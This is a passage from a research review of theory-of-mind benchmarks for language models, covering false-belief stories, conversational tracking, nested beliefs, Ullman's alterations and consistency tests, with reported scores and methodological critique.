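Sclar and colleagues tested 18 kinds of these stories. GPT-4o's lowest score on any kind was 9%, and that of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, was 0%, even though the results cover only first-order questions. Their highest scores were 77% and 75%, on stories with private small talk. When the main event was somebody moving an object from one container to another, as in the Sally-Anne task, GPT-4o got 40% right. This fell to 25% when the stories could also include secret observers and people who weren't paying attention.

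The program chose all of these stories because the model being tested did badly on them. The scores therefore show that GPT-4o got many simple stories wrong in 2024, but not how often it would fail on a story someone happened to write.

### Keeping track of a conversation

In most conversations nobody announces who has missed what. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, built a test from 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one of them, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole exchange and answers several questions about the same piece of information:

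- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model lists the people, and also answers yes or no for each person.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again gives a list and a set of yes-or-no answers.

All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke. Kim and colleagues therefore report a strict measure, "All", which gives credit only if a model gets every question in the set right, not counting the belief question that it answers in its own words. A stricter version counts that question too.

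In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time but scored only 12.3% on "All", partly because fewer than 40% of its lists of who knew a piece of information were fully correct. With a chain of thought, its "All" score rose to 26.6%. A much smaller model that Kim and colleagues had trained on other conversations from the test reached 53.7%.

A rerun in 2026 found much higher scores. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4% on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The rerun used a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets, with a similar mix of difficulty. It also used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to grade answers, whereas the original grader matched words and calculated how similar sentences were. These changes make the old and new scores hard to compare exactly, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 55-point rise.

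Models still had the most trouble listing who knows something. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, included a man called Nathaniel among those who knew about a trip to Ecuador, although he had joined the conversation after the story about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left out someone who had been present, apparently because he never said anything to confirm that he had taken in the information.

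People scored 87.5% on "All", which means they got 28 of 32 question sets completely right. Eleven student volunteers answered the sets, with one student per set. They answered only three of the question types, the belief question with two options and the two lists, because Kim and colleagues thought yes-or-no questions would be redundant after a list. Models had to get five types right. This difference probably gives people only a small advantage, since someone who has just written a correct list is unlikely to contradict it. With so few sets, the data are compatible with a true score anywhere from about 72% to 95%, if the sets are treated as independent. GPT-5.5 is probably still below people on this test, but the gap could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

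Jones and colleagues cite the same human figure as the rerun, but compare it with a GPT-4 figure of 26.6% rather than 12.3%. Both GPT-4 figures are correct, and they differ because the model used a chain of thought in only one case.

### Forty-six kinds of task

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, looked for weaknesses by testing as many parts of theory of mind as they could. They turned 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology, into short scenes with multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 drafted much of the material from their specifications, and 49 people helped check it. The final set has 8,513 entries in Chinese and English.

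Tong and colleagues tested 22 models, which had to answer with only a letter and no written reasoning. Each model saw every question five times, with the four options in a different order each time, so that favoring the first option would not help. The Llama 2 models from 2023 got 45–55% right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, got more than 80%.

Scores on the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks are too high to separate good models from better ones. On many of these questions, the average across all 22 models was between 90% and 100%, even though several were small and old. Models also did well on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language, with most scores between 80% and 95%. Accuracy on questions about second-order false beliefs was about 15 points lower than on first-order ones.

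One of the new tasks draws on the fable of the blind men and the elephant. The model has to recognise that somebody who perceives a thing through only one sense may misunderstand it. The models averaged about 50% on this task, compared with over 70% on a task about what a reader knows.

They did worst on questions about perception, such as how a scene looks to someone standing elsewhere. The median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so the models seem to have been fairly consistently biased toward wrong answers. This gap is striking because, in the causal schema, what people see is the starting point for what they believe. However, a model that can't work out the geometry of a scene may still reason correctly about beliefs once a story states who saw what, as most false-belief stories do.

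### Longer stories and deeper nesting

The classic Sally-Anne story no longer distinguishes between models. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 got the story's question right every time, but scored only 75% and 87% on randomly generated stories of the same length. A program called StorySim generated these stories, in which characters move between rooms, along with questions such as where Bob thinks Alice is. Twelve students averaged 96% on a sample of StorySim questions.

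Getachew and Saparov also tested models on 100-event stories with second-order questions, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. In the 2026 version of their study, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 scored only nine points apart on these questions, though the models were released years apart. Progress on short stories has therefore not fully carried over to long ones.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models of any study here, with up to five levels of belief. One example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is just where it went, though the question sounds very hard.

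To rule this out, You et al. built a new test, HopToM, from stories in which a different event determines each level of belief. Suppose Amy and Ben see the cake in the fridge together, and Amy later moves it to the cupboard alone. The move determines where Amy thinks the cake is, but their seeing it together determines where she thinks Ben thinks it is. HopToM has 1,000 questions with a separate event for every level, compared with only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions in an older test, Hi-ToM.

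The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model got right when it had to answer in its own words, without extended reasoning. The last row comes from a small pilot study with people.

| | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order | 5th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
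| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

GPT-6 Sol did better than the people at every level except the third, where they were about equal. But the pilot had only twenty participants, who read three stories each and couldn't look back at them when answering, whereas the models had access to the text throughout. The participants got 58% of the first-order questions right, so memory was probably a large part of their difficulty.

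Models answer far more accurately when they reason first. With extended thinking on, the four models' average score rose from 20.0% to 60.5% on fourth-order questions and from 21.9% to 57.9% on fifth-order ones. On Hi-ToM, which rarely needs a separate event for each level of belief, the same models scored between 62.5% and 80.3% with a chain of thought.

The form of the question can affect scores more than how deeply the beliefs are nested. You et al. gave the models the written stories again, this time with seven answers to choose from. Across all the questions about these stories, including easier ones added for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, GPT-6 Sol barely changed, from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. GPT-6 Sol therefore scored well above Claude Opus 5.5 when the models wrote their own answers, but far below it when they chose from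 a list.

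## Why can a benchmark score mislead about how a model reasons?

A model can score well without using the ability a test targets, or score badly for reasons largely unrelated to that ability. Both happened in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

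GPT-4 scored below people, mostly because it answered that there wasn't enough information in the story to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model from Meta, scored above people. But the correct answer was "no" in every story, so a model that always assumed the speaker didn't know would get full marks. The researchers then wrote stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker did know. Llama 2 answered these much as it answered stories that gave no clue.

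### Stories that models may have seen

The text that language models learn from includes many versions of the Sally-Anne story, along with the answer. Researchers call it contamination when a test's own items are in the training data. A model may then be able to answer from memory.

*MuSeToM* (2026) describes two ways to check for contamination. Researchers can name a test and ask the model to produce an example from it, or give the model the first sentence of a story and ask for the next one. Neither check found contamination in a sample of stories from BigToM and another test, OpenToM, though such checks can't rule it out. Getachew and Saparov instead searched a large collection of web pages for any run of five words from their computer-generated stories, and found none.

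These methods detect copied wording, but they would miss a model that has only learned the usual plot, in which someone leaves, an object moves, and the right answer is where the object was before. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same logic as the published ones, and the only significant drop in scores was GPT-3.5's on the faux pas test. Memorised wording therefore can't explain most of the scores in that study, but a memorised plot still could.

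A related problem, which Hu and colleagues call "training away", arises when researchers publish a model's failures and the developer then updates the model on those items. The model passes them without working any differently. Outsiders can't see what goes into a commercial model's updates, and the questions researchers send it may become training data. New items therefore help only until the next update. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models, since anyone can keep a copy that never changes. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gave this problem as a reason for not supplying a program that generates test items. A model could train on the program's output and pass, and researchers would still not know what it had learned.

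### What word statistics can explain

A model can also get a new story right by relying on which things usually go together. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. Asked where Anne will look for the fork, a model might answer "the kitchen" only because forks are usually there.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of people's behaviour such statistics could explain. They gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which one character puts an object in a first location, such as a box, and another moves it to a second, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or is away. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the". The researchers then compared the probabilities that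 a model gave to the two locations:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{first location}) - \log P(\text{second location})$$

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.03, the log odds are log 2, or about 0.69. A positive value means the model favours the object's original location, which is the right answer when the character did not see the move. The researchers varied which location the passage mentioned first and last, so a model could not do well just by naming the container mentioned first or last.

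Fourteen of the 41 models gave significantly different log odds depending on whether the character had seen the move. The best models favoured the right location in 74.5% of passages, and the average across all models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In an earlier study with the same passages, 613 people each completed one, and 82.7% of their answers were correct.

Trott and colleagues predicted people's answers from each model's log odds, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. This improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's log odds captured everything that affected people's answers. The log odds of the most human-like model alone explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

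The models did reproduce a smaller effect, which came from wording. People chose the first location more often when the sentence said John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said he "looks" for it. The models had the same tendency on average, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of their range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is uncertain or false, which a model could learn from text.

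*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if word statistics fully predicted people's answers, experience of language might be enough to produce theory of mind. An effect that word statistics don't explain suggests that people also rely on something else, such as other kinds of experience or an innate ability.

However, the unexplained part of the human effect depends on which models are tested. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and the study left out the much larger commercial models. If a future model accounted for the whole human effect, this would show that text can teach the behaviour, but not how the model produces it. A network trained only on text could still have learned to keep a record of what each character has seen.

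### The transparent bag

Ullman's paper is the best-known attempt to show that a model had passed without understanding. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as what she believes is in the bag. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag is transparent and Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

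Other changes had the same result. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of at least 87% when Sam couldn't read, when she believed a friend who had told her to ignore the label, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is at school. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a probability of 99%, even though Mark moved it himself.

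Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred simple products right but can't multiply 213 by 261, it would be misleading to say it multiplies with 99% accuracy. The failure suggests that it never learned a general method.

But the model's answers also depended on details that have nothing to do with Sam's mind. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating" instead of a statement about her belief, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, apparently because the text contained an extra space.

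Ullman assumed that these changes wouldn't trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving altered stories to 757 people. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, accept that researchers should measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. They add that the models still did significantly worse than people, so human errors explain only part of the problem.

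An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. To get the transparent-bag story right, a reader has to know what "transparent" means and realise that someone reading the bag's label will also see what is inside. Mentioning the label makes this harder, because a reader may assume the writer did so for a reason, while someone watching the scene could ignore it.

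Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where models went wrong. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one piece of information at a time to 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times.

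| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |

GPT-4 improved most when the story said that Anna recognised the ice cream, so it didn't fail because it needed to be told that people can see through the container. The last two rows show that a longer story, or just any mention of her mind, would not have helped as much.

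Pi and colleagues treat the missing step as common sense. It could equally be part of theory of mind, since the step from what someone sees to what they believe is the first link in the causal schema. Stating that Anna recognises the ice cream comes close to stating her belief. The experiment locates the failure well, but whether the failure counts against GPT-4's theory of mind depends on whether theory of mind includes this step.

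Newer models have overcome some of these problems. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case models had trained on the originals. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all using extended reasoning, got most of the stories about misleading labels right. But they scored near zero on stories about moved objects when the containers were transparent or when the object sat on top of a container instead of inside it.

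In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower should be in plain view. Claude seems to have followed a familiar plot instead of the details, though the researchers think the difficulty is picturing the scene. The question is also slightly unclear, because Adu might head for the chest before noticing the flower.

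Some failures have even less to do with reasoning about minds, but they lower a benchmark score just as errors about beliefs do. When Getachew and Saparov examined wrong answers about their long stories, they found that R1 had most often run out of space in the middle of a long chain of thought, while GPT-4 had most often replied that it didn't have enough information.

### Letting a program keep track of the story

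Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to find out how much of the difficulty lies in following events. They built a system called PDDL-MIND, after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. It works in three steps:

1. A language model translates the story into a description of the starting situation and a list of actions, such as opening a cupboard or telling somebody something.
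2. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order. It skips any action that is impossible in the current situation, and records how each of the others changes it.
3. The language model reads this record and answers the question.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about the beliefs and goals of someone moving around a house, and MuMa-ToM, which has 900 questions about several people acting and talking. The table shows results for GPT-4o answering from the story with a chain of thought, GPT-4o using only the translated actions, and the full system.

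| | Story only | Translated actions | Full system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |

Translating the story accounts for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 gained on MuMa-ToM, and the program's record accounts for the rest. The full system calls the language model three times instead of once, which may explain some of the gain from translation, but running the program requires no further calls.

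Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these tests mainly because they translate and track events unreliably, not because they reason badly about beliefs. The errors they examined seem to suggest the opposite. Of 40 questions that the full system got wrong, 13 involved a wrong or incomplete record. In the other 27, the record was right but the model made a mistake about beliefs or about what would have happened otherwise.

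The two findings are compatible. The program had already removed most of the tracking errors, so it is unsurprising that most of the remaining errors were reasoning errors. If two-thirds of the remaining errors were reasoning errors, they affected about 8% of all questions. Without the program, GPT-4o got 39% of the questions wrong on one test and 58% on the other.

The larger problem is that the program does some of the theory-of-mind reasoning itself, because it tracks who has seen each object and who has heard each remark. In the Sally-Anne story, a record of what Sally saw almost gives the answer. The improvement therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could already reason well about beliefs and only lost track of where things were.

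On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o already got 85.3% of the belief questions right, and the full system raised this only to 91.0%. Most of the gain came from questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Accuracy on belief questions improved much more on MuMa-ToM, from 57.8% to 88.7%. In one remaining error on MMToM-QA, an inverse inference, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The model's answer was that she was looking for chips, although leaving them suggests that she wanted something else.

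The system also improved GPT-4o's average on the conversations in FANTOM from 45.3% to 78.5%.

Getachew and Saparov separated tracking from belief reasoning in a different way. They paired questions such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is with questions about the same event that don't mention beliefs, such as where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Every model got fewer of the belief questions right. This suggests that tracking is not the only difficulty, but the comparison is imperfect because models have to work out which event matters for the belief questions, while the other questions include that information.

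### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Almost all of these tests require a model to state what somebody believes or will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this is not enough, because a model may predict someone correctly and then fail to use the prediction when it acts. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difference as a gap between knowing and doing.

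Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. They measured how well a model adapted by its average regret, the reward it missed per round:

$$\text{regret per round} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{t=1}^{100} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best reply would have earned. A win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against rock, a player who always plays paper has a regret of 0, and one who plays at random has an average regret of 1.

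Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97, about the same as random play. Acting on its own predictions would have cut its regret to 0.05. Mixtral, another open model, did better, with a regret of 0.54. A simple learning program that kept a table of moves and rewards got 0.08.

Better predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers told the newer Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to do, its regret was still 0.24. By contrast, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1 had a regret of only 0.07, even though it predicted the opponent's move correctly just 63.7% of the time.

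These results are good evidence that these models use different processes to make the predictions and the choices. They are weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The prediction scores also depend on how researchers prompt the model. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97% to 60% when they phrased the task as a question, and to 34% when the model reasoned before answering.

A model can also adapt to a partner without representing the partner's mental states. For example, it can beat an opponent that always plays rock by counting the opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define both abilities by what a system does and not by whether it represents anyone's mental states. Their test is therefore more useful for judging how well a model would work with people than for finding out whether it reasons as people do.

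### Rules about behaviour

Researchers who study animals have argued about a similar problem for decades. In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello around 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for food its rival couldn't see, which suggests it understood what its rival saw. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli objected that it could instead have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "a dominant animal takes food when nothing stands between its face and the food".

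Povinelli and Derek Penn argued in 2007 that the existing experiments could not rule out such rules. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the logical problem. An animal can't observe a mental state directly, so it has to infer the state from some visible cue $c$. Suppose that it infers the state $s(c)$ and then predicts the behaviour $p(s(c))$. Another animal could get the same result from a rule that goes straight from the cue to the behaviour:

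$$h(c) = p(s(c))$$

For any finite set of observations, there is a rule that fits them all. This also applies to observations of a language model, but the model's cues are phrases such as "while she was away", and it has seen far more examples than any chimpanzee.

The philosopher Marta Halina replied in 2015 that this is only a version of a general sceptical problem about anything scientists can't observe, and that animal researchers can have evidence without solving it. One reason to agree is that the number of separate rules grows quickly. If ten cues can each affect ten kinds of behaviour, an animal needs a hundred rules to link them directly. If it infers from any of the cues that its rival has seen the food, and predicts all the behaviours from that, it needs only twenty. The mental explanation is therefore simpler, though a large network may have room for a great many rules.

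The most promising experiments use a cue whose meaning the animal can't have learned by watching others. In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed letting chimpanzees try on two kinds of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, and then testing whether they treat a person differently depending on which pair the person wears. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a version of this test in 2019, using a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes had found that they could see through it up close, and others had tried one that was solid. The apes then watched a person stand behind the barrier while an object moved. Only those that knew the barrier as solid looked to where a person who had missed the move would search. The study relied on where the apes looked before the person searched, and results from this kind of measure have failed to replicate in toddlers. Lurz also objects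 to this type of design in principle, because an animal might learn only that some barriers block a line of gaze, without attributing sight to anyone.

Researchers could give language models a similar test. A story might explain that blue screens look solid but anyone behind one can see out, while red screens block the view. Sally then stands behind a screen while Anne moves the marble. Changing only the screen's colour changes where Sally will look, and a second story could swap what the colours mean so that neither is always linked to Sally seeing the move. A control question about which screen people can see through would identify models that had missed the explanation. People could take the same test. A model that passed might still be following a rule about lines of sight, but it couldn't be relying on the familiar plot or on what it had read about blue screens.

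## Do a model's answers about minds fit together?

A reasoner with a single causal schema should give consistent answers. Suppose it predicts that a man who wants an orange will open the basket he believes holds oranges. If it then sees him open that basket, it should become more confident that he wants an orange. It should also make similar predictions when the story is about films instead of fruit.

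A model's answers can be consistent with each other without being right. For example, a reasoner might assume that people seek out food they dislike. It would predict that a man who hates oranges will open a basket of oranges, and if it saw him open the basket, it would infer that he hates oranges. Most people would call both answers wrong, but they follow from the same assumption about how people act. Checking for consistency can therefore reveal a theory of mind unlike the human one, which a test scored against human answers would miss.

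### Fruit and films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this kind. In its setting, ContainerWorld, a man stands beside a box, and a basket is about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and he can't see inside. The researchers varied what he believes is in the two containers (nine combinations), which fruits he likes (three, because he never dislikes both) and what the containers really hold (nine), which made 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 stories. For each story, they asked GPT-4o which container he would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

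They then wrote MovieWorld, in which every ContainerWorld story has a counterpart with the same logical structure, but with waiting in place of walking. A man at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and each lasts two hours, so he can't see the first and still catch the start of the second.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's choices with a rule-based version of the human schema, in which the man takes the nearer option unless he believes that only the farther one has something he likes. They also tested versions with parts removed to see whether GPT-4o was ignoring beliefs, desires or costs. The table shows how often GPT-4o's choices matched each version, as Muchovej and colleagues report in an earlier copy of the paper.

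| Schema | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and costs | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Costs only (always the nearer option) | 74.1% | 45.3% |

The full schema fits best in both worlds, but much less well in MovieWorld. We can work out where GPT-4o went wrong from these percentages. Under the full schema, the man should go to the basket in 36 stories, and GPT-4o sent him there in 34 of them. It also sent him there in 29 stories where he should have taken the box. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o chose the later film in all 36 of the corresponding stories, but also in 97 others. In both worlds, it almost always passed up the nearer option when that was worthwhile. The main difference was that it gave less weight to inconvenience in MovieWorld, where it often had the man wait 85 minutes for no benefit.

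That makes the failure look narrower than "no abstract theory of mind" suggests. The two worlds are equivalent only if people dislike waiting as they dislike walking, and someone at a festival may not mind waiting. The wording may matter too. Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) printed prompts with a shorter version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*. In them, they ask which container the man "would" take fruit from, but which screening he "should" go to.

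### Running the schema backwards

Muchovej and colleagues also tested inverse inferences by telling GPT-4o what the man did and asking it to infer his beliefs, his desires or both. They then made three comparisons that do not assume GPT-4o reasons as people do.

First, they correlated GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers to the matching stories in the other. Second, in what they call the Bayesian check, they applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions to calculate what it should infer, and correlated the result with what it did infer. Third, in the validity check, they tested whether GPT-4o, given each inference, would predict the action that led to it. Suppose the man walks to the basket and GPT-4o infers that he likes only oranges. The inference passes if GPT-4o also predicts that a man who likes only oranges would walk to the basket.

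| What GPT-4o had to give | Correlation between worlds | Bayesian check, MovieWorld | Validity, ContainerWorld | Validity, MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.48 | | | |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.03 | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.57 | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires | 0.39 | 0.13 | 55.6% | 88.9% |

In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's inferences did not correlate positively with what its own predictions implied. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, and that it lacks a consistent theory of mind.

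The validity scores support the milder conclusion that GPT-4o's answers fitted together partly, and in some places hardly at all. Each story appears once with each of the two actions, so inferences that ignored the action would pass half the time. In ContainerWorld, the scores for desires and for the joint question are close to 50%. In MovieWorld, however, all three scores are above 80%, and the desire inferences also did fairly well on the Bayesian check.

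The results for beliefs are the strangest, because they agree well between the two worlds but not with GPT-4o's own predictions. This may be because every prompt also stated what the containers really held or what the films really were. If GPT-4o tended to assume that the man knew this, it would make the same error in both worlds. This can't be the whole explanation, since belief inferences that depended only on the real contents would have a validity score of 50%.

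Muchovej and colleagues expected anyone with a theory of mind to score at or near the maximum, but they didn't give the test to people. In Baker and colleagues' food-truck experiments, Bayesian inversion predicted people's average belief ratings well but not perfectly, so people might also score below the maximum.

The study also covers only one model, which the researchers tested in November 2024. They expect other models to do no better, because language models have trouble recovering causal structure from statistical patterns. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication on a reasoning model. One obstacle is that the method needs the probability a model gives each possible answer, which Muchovej and colleagues couldn't get for Claude 3.5, for example.

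### Knowing about the mould

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, concentrated on the link from belief to action. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. They ask three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

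Gu and colleagues wrote 1,147 stories like this with the help of language models. The stories cover ten kinds of everyday situation and never use words such as "sees" or "thinks" to point to what someone knows. They kept a story only if three people all judged it sound. The table shows the accuracy of some of the 21 models they tested. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
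|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores as low as 15% can't come from guessing. Many models seem to have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, though only the models had read about it. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people but is far stronger. Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

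The high scores in the first column are weak evidence that a model can track what a character knows, because the main character is unaware in every story. A model could get full marks by always answering "no". The smallest Llama model tested, with one billion parameters, scored 91.8%, while the three-billion-parameter model scored 62.1%. The smaller model probably said "no" more often. The gap between the columns may therefore partly reflect a bias towards certain answers rather than what a model knows about Mary.

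Asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. Its reasoning covered what he would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the toolbox held a snake, but not whether he could know it was there.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the character would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether the character's action was reasonable. Claude could evidently infer an action from a belief, but often didn't until the prompt drew attention to the belief. The step it often missed, deciding that someone's mental state matters, is the first of the two that *Mind Your Theory* separates. The reminder helped GPT-4o less,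 which still got only 42.2% of the judgment questions right.

### Can models recover from the gap?

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß asked whether models can't apply what they know about a belief, or can but don't. They tested three small open models using reminders, solved examples, and a brief round of extra training on solved examples just before each question.

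The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did at predicting behaviour in SimpleToM. On the awareness question, it got 99.4% right without help.

| Help given | Behaviour questions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Extra training | 37.1% |
| Reminder of the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and extra training | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement therefore required no change to the network, which favours the view that the model has the ability but doesn't use it. However, Saxena and colleagues point out that better scores don't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, because the examples might have supplied some. The same examples also lowered Llama's accuracy on the judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had made it take more account of what characters know, both scores should have risen.

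The size of the gap also depends on the test. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models. On OpenToM, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on DynToM, a test of changing mental states, one model did better on the applied questions. OpenToM and DynToM don't pair their questions as neatly as SimpleToM does, but their results make it hard to treat the gap as a general fact about language models.

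Even on SimpleToM, the two studies report different results for the same model. Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B got 54.6% of the judgment questions right, about twice the figure that Saxena and colleagues report. They also report a lower score on the awareness question, 88.1%. Differences in how the researchers posed the questions or scored the answers probably explain the discrepancies, so a gap measured in one format may not carry over to another.

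### Listing every belief in a story

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to list all the beliefs that matter in a story, whereas FANToM asks several questions about one fact. In one *OmniToM* example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should believe that Alice still thinks it is in the box.

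Bawatneh and colleagues compared models' lists with reference lists for 895 stories. They scored each list by its precision $P$, the share of its items that match the reference, and its recall $R$, the share of the reference that it covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a model lists 20 items and 15 of them match the 30 in the reference, its precision is 75%, its recall is 50%, and its $F_1$ score is 60%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about that well, with 61.6%, and most of the others scored between 40% and 60%. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than each character's beliefs. When the researchers gave the models the beliefs and asked them to label each one, the models had particular trouble saying whether a belief was private, shared or public, and got only 56% to 75% of these labels right.

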